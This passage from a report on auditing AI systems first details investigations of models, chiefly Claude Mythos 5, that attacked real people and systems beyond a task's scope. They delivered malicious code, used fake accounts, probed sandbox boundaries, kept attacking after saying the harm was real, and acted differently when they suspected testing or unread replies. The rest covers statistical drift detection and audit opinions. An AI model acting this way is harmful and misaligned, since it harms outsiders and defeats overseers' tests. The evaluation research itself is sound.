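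The other five models had no failures in 44 runs, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

### Correcting the model's apparent mistake

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests it may have innocently mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by correcting the mistake and restarting the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

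When a long run fills the space available for text, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while an AI model invented the tool responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 restarts at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16 additions.

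Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 restarts with 16 additions, which puts the true rate at that point above about 89%. The researchers also stopped the model and asked it about the situation. From about four additions onward, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. More evidence therefore changed its answers but not its actions. If a mistake about the maintainer had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks.

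A direct prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 restarts. The true rate could be from 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 of 25 to three is far too large to be due to chance.

"Continued the attack" includes preparing for one, so not every restart counted this way ended in a completed harmful act. The researchers had also replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral ones, so even the version without additions differed slightly from the one Mythos 5 had in July.

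Most other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three of the models.

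Anthropic ran its own replays of the AISI incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is compatible with the 21% of original runs that included any unsanctioned action, because every replay started from a point that most original runs may never have reached. The comparison between models is fairer than the one in July because all four started from the same text. However, Mythos 5 had written that text, so the other models had to continue a plan they had not made.

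### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three of its own incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real organisations because it believed they were part of a simulation, and it regularly wrote this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

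Part of the evidence came from the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public registry. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to that plan, and edited some versions of the transcript to look more like the real internet. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

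When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, none of the continuations pursued the original plan, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's view of its surroundings affected what it did, but doubt alone was not enough to stop it.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Its answers to questions also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply.

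Another experiment tested whether the model continued mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed, and varied how long before the decision it appeared:

| Model turns between the reminder and the decision | Restarts in which Mythos 5 stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

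A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override the instruction in most restarts. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and found it in the other two incidents it analysed in depth. The effect complicates resampling, because a transcript cut shortly before the harmful act already contains the behaviour that leads up to it. In some restarts the model may cause harm only because it is continuing that behaviour, which it might not have begun if it had started afresh. An auditor can check for this by cutting the transcript at several earlier points and comparing how often the harmful act follows.

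Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, responded to different evidence. It had written that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Anthropic restarted it with three kinds of added evidence:

| Evidence added | Continuations that engaged the company's systems | Continuations that went beyond reading data |
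| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while proof that the company was real made hardly any, since the model was already treating it as real. The two incidents look alike if an auditor describes them only as attacks on real systems, but a clearer statement of scope would probably have done more to prevent this one.

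### A decision to stop that rarely recurred

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into systems unrelated to its task. It eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. An auditor who read only the transcript would be somewhat reassured that the model respects a limit once it notices one.

Anthropic restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the restarts. The recorded decision to stop was therefore lucky, just as a single clean run can come from a case that usually fails.

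What would have happened later depends on whether the model's chances to stop were independent. If each further stretch of ten actions had its own 5.5% chance of a stop, the chance of at least one in *k* stretches would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ᵏ

which is about 49% after 120 actions and 82% after 300. But if the same reasoning led the model to continue every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

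The real company's name played some part. When Anthropic replaced it with a fictional one, the model never stopped. When Anthropic wrote an opening for the model's reasoning that said the situation was real, the model always stopped. With a neutral opening, it stopped 14% of the time. This is the fairer comparison for the result with the "real" opening, because writing the start of the model's reasoning may change its behaviour whatever the words are.

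Anthropic also re-ran the task from the point where the model discovered that its intended target had gone offline, adding instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. The model stopped within four turns every time. This result is more useful to an operator than an estimate of how often the model would have stopped by itself, because the operator can include such instructions in every run.

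### How the starting point changes the result

An auditor may want to know whether a newer model would repeat an older one's failure. Anthropic put nine models at the decisive points of three transcripts and recorded how often each declined to take the next harmful step. These are approximate results for three of them:

| Model | Mythos 5 transcript | Research model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
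| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | just under 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | about 25% | just under 50% |

Opus 5 looks like the safest of the three models on the first transcript alone, but on the second it almost always went ahead, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. The auditor needs more transcripts to determine which model is safest, because more restarts from the same point would provide little information about other cases.

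These tests also covered only one turn, so a model that declined may have gone ahead a few turns later. Mythos 5.1 declined most of the time at all three points. But in restarts from the moment when the research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 stopped within ten turns only about 14% of the time, which was still the highest rate of any model.

### Rebuilding the scenario from the beginning

Anthropic built a new cybersecurity task so that models would not start from another model's actions. The task's only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two is far larger than chance would produce,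 but chance could easily explain the difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues built a larger test for AISI. It had 100 different scenarios, each of which gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to attack it. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Four of the models appear in both tests:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
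| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate in both tests, but the two tests' rates for the newer models differ greatly. Anthropic's rate is about 30 times AISI's for Opus 5 and about 100 times AISI's for Mythos 5.1. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm. Anthropic also used an AI model to run the scenario and try to draw out bad behaviour, so it expects its rates to be higher than a fixed environment would give. It does not know how often the conditions it created arise in real use. Neither set of rates can therefore serve as the failure rate in an audit of deployed models.

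How the models rank can also change with the scenario. In a second test, Anthropic gave them ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70%, although it had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of runs on the cybersecurity task.

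A low rate may also have a cause other than good judgement. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, but when it abandoned an attack, the main reason found in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, as it was for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Such models might do more harm where the attack is easier. Opus 4.8's 8% rate may also be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of space for text.

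Opus 5.5 also made no attempts in three runs of each scenario. That puts the upper bound on the attempt rate in scenarios like these between 1% and 3%, depending on how closely runs of the same scenario agree.

Both investigations depended on AI graders. Anthropic's researchers designed their own graders and read through flagged outputs, but could not check every grade because there were too many. In AISI's experiments, Opus 5 simulated the environment, graded the results and was one of the models under test. If Opus 5 fails to recognise some kind of harm, it might neither simulate a realistic response to that harm nor grade it as a failure. An auditor could have a different model regrade a sample.

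Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope, so its pre-release tests did not reveal the problem before the incidents. It has since added the rebuilt scenarios to those tests. These scenarios should detect the same behaviour if it returns, but they cannot show which other situations the tests still miss.

### Models that suspect a test

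A rerun can be misleading if the model suspects that the situation isn't real. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, and the test would then overstate the danger. The test could also understate the danger, because a model that believes someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual.

In Anthropic's rebuilt cybersecurity task, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm when they did reach it. But Anthropic could not tell how much of the remaining harm came from flaws in the simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that sounded AI-written.

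In 89% of its runs on AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool responses were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the same in 24% of runs, and every other model did so in less than 10%. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but the test can't show whether it would do so as often against real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main resampling results for this reason.

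The opposite problem affects the low rates for Anthropic's newer models, which much more often suspected that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. AISI's researchers do not rule out better training but say they cannot confidently credit it with the lower rates. Anthropic's September analysis gives some separate evidence that training helped, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in another set of tests. This does not settle the question, because those tests were also simulated.

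Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. The incidents support this, since two of the models involved wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Models also make such statements outside tests. The researchers cite an OpenAI report that found them in 0.76% of the traffic from the company's internal use of a model.

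A clean result is harder to interpret because a model can suspect a test without saying so. If an auditor excludes the runs in which the model voiced suspicion and calculates a failure rate from the others, those may still include runs in which it suspected a test. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers, though the question itself may have prompted some of them.

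## Telling ordinary variation from a change in the system

Suppose the refund assistant approved a gift refund in March and refuses the identical request in April. The provider may have updated the model, the shop may have edited the assistant's instructions, or a tool may have started returning different results. An unchanged assistant could also do this. If a case fails with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for a gift refund that fails half the time. If wrong refusals rise across the whole shop, customers may also have started sending harder requests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the system that retrieves documents for the model, user feedback, and the refusal policy can drift too.

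A single mismatch could have come from any of these causes. To tell them apart, the auditor needs samples from both periods and has to keep some conditions the same in both.

### Comparing two samples of outputs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check a model's identity by comparing two samples of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts, several times each, to a reference model and to the service under test, then tests whether one model could have produced both samples. The reference can also be the same service at an earlier date.

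1. Score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
2. Average this score over pairs within the first sample, pairs within the second, and pairs that take one answer from each.
3. Add the two "within" averages and subtract twice the "between" average. If answers match at 12 positions within each sample but at only nine between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For a single model it should be close to zero.
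4. Shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as a watermark or quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model served by one company). Eleven differed from the models Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as different from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

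*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test was much weaker at detecting quantization of smaller models, where the detection rate stayed below 20%. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, which could make an honest provider look dishonest. An auditor who compares a service with its own past largely avoids this problem, because a software change is one of the things the auditor wants to find.

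### Cheaper tests for frequent checks

Later methods need far fewer tokens. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and compares the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens over time. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in tests the method could detect a single step of further training. It works only with services that reveal these log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed them.

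The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its output text alone. They use prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send very short random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Each later check sends five of the kept prompts three times each.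 If both answers to each prompt are equally likely and the runs are independent, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to each of the five prompts in only one of every 1,024 checks, on average.

Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

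These tests react to any change, including harmless ones. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service converted tokens to text. The tests can also miss changes that matter to an auditor, because a prompt sent straight to the provider's model bypasses the shop's instructions and order database. A positive result is a reason to measure the failure rate again.

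### How many runs it takes to notice a rise

Say the refund assistant failed in 3 of 300 runs before an update and 6 of 300 after it. The observed rate doubled, but if the true rate had stayed the same, at least six of the nine failures would fall in the later sample by chance about a quarter of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

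*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent runs before the update and the same number after it.

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs needed on each side | Failures expected before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

Each of the last three rows shows a doubling of the failure rate, and detecting the doubling takes roughly the same number of failures in each case. When failures are a hundred times rarer, collecting that many takes a hundred times as many runs.

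Using the same cases before and after the suspected change helps, because differences in their difficulty then largely cancel. With Khurdi's intraclass correlation of 0.212, this reduces the number of runs needed by roughly a fifth. If the auditor already knows very precisely that the old failure rate was 1%, a little over 1,000 new runs are enough to detect a doubling.

Failing to find a difference between two versions is weak evidence that nothing changed. With 300 runs of each version, the auditor would usually miss a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. An auditor who needs to know whether the new version meets the acceptance threshold should test a sample of its runs against that threshold.

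### Checking continuously without false alarms

The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one test at a planned time. An operator who repeats the test whenever a new result arrives risks another false alarm each time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common form of repeated testing that re-tests a moving window of recent grades at the 5% level. This method raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

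A test based on betting avoids this. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each run, bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 1%. A failure doubles the money, and a success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. The bet is fair if the claim is true, because the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

A bettor who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the total after every run and raise the alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

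Six failures in the first 100 runs would turn the dollar into about $25, while only one failure would leave 73 cents. If the failure rate has doubled to 2%, the money reaches $20 after 800 to 900 runs on average. For a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the corresponding bet takes more than 80,000 runs on average.

A change that comes late takes longer to detect. After 1,000 runs at the old rate, the auditor will typically have about four cents left of the original dollar and must win back the loss before the alarm can sound. Restarting with a new dollar every month solves this, but each restart carries its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

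*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that bets on the difference between two versions of a model, so the auditor doesn't need to know the old rate. Both versions answer the same prompts, a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity, and a small neural network learns from the earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. The auditor can also set a tolerance, which makes every bet pay slightly less than fair odds, so that small differences in behaviour don't accumulate and trigger an alarm.

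In one experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models in stages. With up to 2,000 answers, their test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

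### When the grader changes

An apparent change in the failure rate may also come from an update to an AI grader. Li proposes keeping a set of old outputs with fixed human grades and having the current grader mark them again at regular intervals. Changes in the assistant can't affect these outputs, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human grades shifts, the grader has changed.

Li runs one betting test on the live outcomes and another on this fixed set. The procedure attributes an alarm on the live outcomes to the system only if the test on the fixed set raises no alarm beforehand or for a specified period afterwards. In 60 simulated streams, Li switched the grader from one Gemini model to another, and the procedure identified the grader as the cause every time. When a stricter grading prompt caused false alarms about the system, the procedure correctly identified the grader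 as the cause in 110 of 120 streams. The system may have changed at the same time as the grader, so the auditor still has to grade the live outcomes again with a grader that works.

Li also found that pooling scores across topics can hide a real decline. When quality fell mildly on only one topic, a test on the combined scores never detected it, but separate tests for each topic sometimes did.

### When the cases change

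A change in the mix of cases can look just like a decline in the assistant. In this invented example, the two have almost the same effect on the failure rate:

| | Ordinary requests | Foreign-currency requests | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 95% of uses, 1% fail | 5% of uses, 10% fail | 1.45% |
| More foreign customers | 85% of uses, 1% fail | 15% of uses, 10% fail | 2.35% |
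| A worse assistant | 95% of uses, 2% fail | 5% of uses, 10% fail | 2.40% |

If kind of case *i* makes up a share *W*ᵢ of uses before and *W*ᵢ′ after, and fails at rates *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ′, the change in the overall rate is

Σ (*W*ᵢ′ − *W*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ + Σ *W*ᵢ′(*p*ᵢ′ − *p*ᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of new failure rates on the same kinds of case. The calculation doesn't work for a new kind of case, because it has no earlier failure rate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares failure rates only on a mix of cases that both periods share, and attributes the rest of the change to the shift in cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has fallen sharply for any subgroup, then looks for a shift in a few features that could explain the drop.

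The failure rate on the same cases can change even when the system has not. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital's patients become somewhat younger, the predictions remain sound and no alarm is needed. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the program starts to fail on patients it used to get right, although nobody has changed it. The refund assistant would also start to fail if the shop extended its deadline from 30 days to 60 without changing the assistant's instructions.

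Fixed cases, graded by the old policy, separate most of these causes:

| What changes | Where to look first |
| --- | --- |
| Answers to fixed prompts sent straight to the provider's model | The model or the provider's software and chips |
| Outcomes on fixed cases run through the whole assistant, but not the provider's answers | The shop's instructions, tools or data |
| Outcomes in live use, but not on fixed cases | The mix of cases, or the policy |
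| Marks on old outputs with human grades | The grader |

### Changes that reach only some users

Samples taken before and after a date can miss a change that affects only part of the traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change then raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. At 0.8%, a sample of 15 independent requests would have had an 89% chance of containing no misrouted requests.

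The requests were not independent, because once one of a user's requests reached a faulty server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others had none. Anthropic admits it struggled to tell the early reports from normal variation and relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To catch such a fault, an auditor should send test requests from several accounts and at different times.

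Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude for weeks. Anthropic traced problems in Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes, including an instruction to be less wordy that it added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April. Each change affected different traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. By the formula above, detecting a fall in score from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 tasks on each side.

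An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ notes that the symptoms match Anthropic's account, though it does not confirm every claim. Logs like these can reveal a change that fixed tests miss, but the analyst has to check that the tasks did not change.

### When an old finding stops applying

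Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, argue that audits have to continue during operation because developers regularly retrain AI systems after launch. Not every change requires a completely new audit, though. How much of the old evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Change | What the auditor should do |
| --- | --- |
| New or retrained model | Treat the finding as expired and draw a new sample |
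| New instructions, tools or permissions | Do the same for every harm the change could affect |
| New serving software or chips | Compare outcomes on fixed cases, and draw a new sample if they differ |
| New mix of familiar cases | Reweight the old failure rates |
| New kind of case | Sample the new kind |
| New policy | Grade the stored outcomes again, if the assistant did not change |

A new model needs a new sample even if its maker calls the update minor, because successive releases of Claude Opus disagreed on a few of Han's cases. New permissions need particular attention because they can create harms that the first audit had no reason to count. If the shop lets the assistant send emails, its record of correct refund decisions is no evidence of what it will disclose in those emails.

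The provider may not announce a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that, of four providers asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details. The opinion article *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026) mentions a pending class action in which customers accuse Anthropic of wrongfully degrading its paid plans between March and May 2026.

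If the provider doesn't announce changes, an auditor can run one of the inexpensive tests every day and investigate when it raises an alarm. After an alarm, the old finding has firm support only up to the last check that showed no change, and the operator should treat later outcomes as unaudited until someone has sampled them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise one-letter prompts and keep answering them as before, so the auditor should mix in some ordinary customer requests.

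## Writing the audit opinion and adding evidence that outcomes cannot give

An auditor's finding covers only the system, uses and harms that the auditor sampled, so the opinion has to state those limits. Here is an invented opinion on the refund assistant that the evidence supports:

> Between 1 September and 30 November 2026, version 4.2 of the refund assistant handled 30,000 customer requests. We drew 628 of them at random. Two people separately graded each decision against the shop's refund policy of 1 August, and a third settled their disagreements. The assistant had refused a valid refund in two of the 628. We conclude with 95% confidence that it did so in fewer than 1% of the 30,000. We did not examine any other kind of failure. This opinion expires on 28 February 2027, or as soon as the shop or its provider changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

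"Version 4.2" has to refer to a list that includes the provider's dated model, because the shop's own version number may stay the same when the model changes. The opinion also states that the 1% is a share of all requests. If only half of those requests were valid, the assistant may have refused up to 2% of the customers who were owed a refund.

A careless auditor might overstate the evidence from the same sample by writing, "The refund assistant is safe and reliable, with a failure rate of 0.3%." The figure is the share of wrong refusals in the sample, and the true rate could be three times as high. The word "safe" covers harms that nobody graded, such as leaking a stranger's address. The word "is" implies that a finding about three months will hold indefinitely. Customers who pay in a foreign currency may also read "reliable" as a promise about their requests, but the sample contains too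 few of those requests to support it.

Sometimes the auditor should give no opinion. For instance, if the shop cannot say which model produced the outputs, the auditor can describe the sample but cannot attribute the result to a system.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Professional auditors give two levels of assurance, which the international standard ISAE 3000 defines for work other than checking financial accounts. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the assistant met the criterion." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assistant did not meet the criterion."

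Suppose an auditor of the refund assistant reads the shop's monitoring reports, questions two managers and checks 30 decisions, finding all of them correct. That could support limited assurance. But 30 correct decisions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so a reader who takes "nothing has come to our attention" to mean that the failure rate is below 1% has misread the opinion. The auditor can prevent this by stating the number of decisions checked beside the conclusion.

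A 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. Reasonable assurance also requires the auditor to judge the risks that the logs were incomplete or that the graders misunderstood the policy, and no formula includes those risks.

### Who has to prove what

A system can pass or fail an audit on the same sample, depending on what the auditor presumes at the start. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test of one of two presumptions. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, it passes unless the evidence shows otherwise, but if the auditor presumes that it does not, the operator has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption.

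If the threshold is a 1% failure rate and the sample is 100 outcomes, the auditor needs at least four failures to overturn a presumption of compliance at the 5% level. But even a sample with no failures can't overturn a presumption of non-compliance, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is nearly 3%. With zero to three failures, the result therefore depends on the starting presumption.

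The presumption also affects how much evidence the operator will offer. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the presumption. If the law presumes compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible. Requiring significance is also a problem because a test can give significant evidence against its starting presumption but never for it. An auditor who presumes compliance could therefore keep collecting data on a fair tool forever without getting a significant result.

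In the invented opinion above, the auditor assumes non-compliance unless the evidence shows otherwise, which suits a shop that wants to advertise a low failure rate. A regulator who wants to fine the shop would normally have to assume compliance and show that the shop had not complied.

### What more access adds

Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Their main reason is that developers can train many different models from the same data, training procedure or architecture, so none of these determines how the model in use behaves. Querying the model also exposes few trade secrets, works on systems of any design, and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen.

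Auditing outcomes may not always be enough. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, when its data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who looked only at outcomes might have noticed more angry posts, but one who read the design records could have asked about the weighting before it did any harm.

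The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant wrongly refused fewer than 1% of requests last quarter | A random sample of outcomes, and the policy |
| It would handle a new kind of request acceptably | The ability to query it |
| It has no dangerous ability that its ordinary answers conceal | The model's internals, and permission to train a copy further |
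| The developer took reasonable care | Design records, test results and interviews |
| The date format caused this refusal | The full record of the case, and reruns with the date changed |

For a system whose outputs vary, the token probabilities are a useful middle level of access, as in the forecasts of rare harmful answers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy a little further. If a dangerous ability quickly appears, it was probably already present in the original model but hidden, or suppressed by training. Information about how the developer built and tested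 the model helps the auditor decide where to look. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds that tampering with the training data may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so an auditor has to examine the development process as well.

Cen and Alur reply mainly with practical objections. Full access could expose trade secrets and personal data or help attackers, and auditors cannot redesign their methods around the internals of every system. Casper and colleagues address the security concerns with safeguards such as restricted interfaces, work on the developer's premises and legal duties of confidentiality. Both sides accept that auditors need more than queries to support some claims, so they disagree less than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper implies.

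Even with more access, an auditor still needs the random sample. An input found by searching the model's internals shows that a failure is possible, but not how often customers encounter it. A copy of the model that has been trained further is a different system, and its failure rate can differ from the original's.

Later tests give reason to doubt one of Cen and Alur's arguments for querying, that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. In the tests after the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, several models suspected that their surroundings were simulated. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in August 2026 the research lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when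 the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing in its input indicates that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because sampling can estimate the current failure rate but cannot show how the model will behave in situations that have not yet occurred.

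Staff can reveal what the logs omit. An engineer may know that the logging software crashed one weekend, or that colleagues removed some awkward cases from the test set. Staff collecting material for an outside evaluator noticed that Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Chiodo also thinks that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents help them no more than none at all. That overstates it, since the refund auditor needs the logs more than anything else. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the law may require interviews in an external audit. An interview is only testimony, so the auditor should check it against other records.

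### The customer harmed by one decision

A low failure rate does not help a customer whom the assistant wrongly refuses. Cen and Alur acknowledge that a statistical test may not show whether the system made a mistake in a specific case, and that black-box evidence does not necessarily lead to a remedy for the person affected.

The overall failure rate also misstates the chance that a refused customer has a valid claim. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests, correctly refusing 1,000 and wrongly refusing another 100. Its failure rate is 1%, but about 9% of the 1,100 refused customers have a valid claim. A shop that responds to a complaint about a refusal by saying its assistant is "99% accurate" is quoting the wrong number, and neither rate is enough to decide whether that customer's claim is valid.

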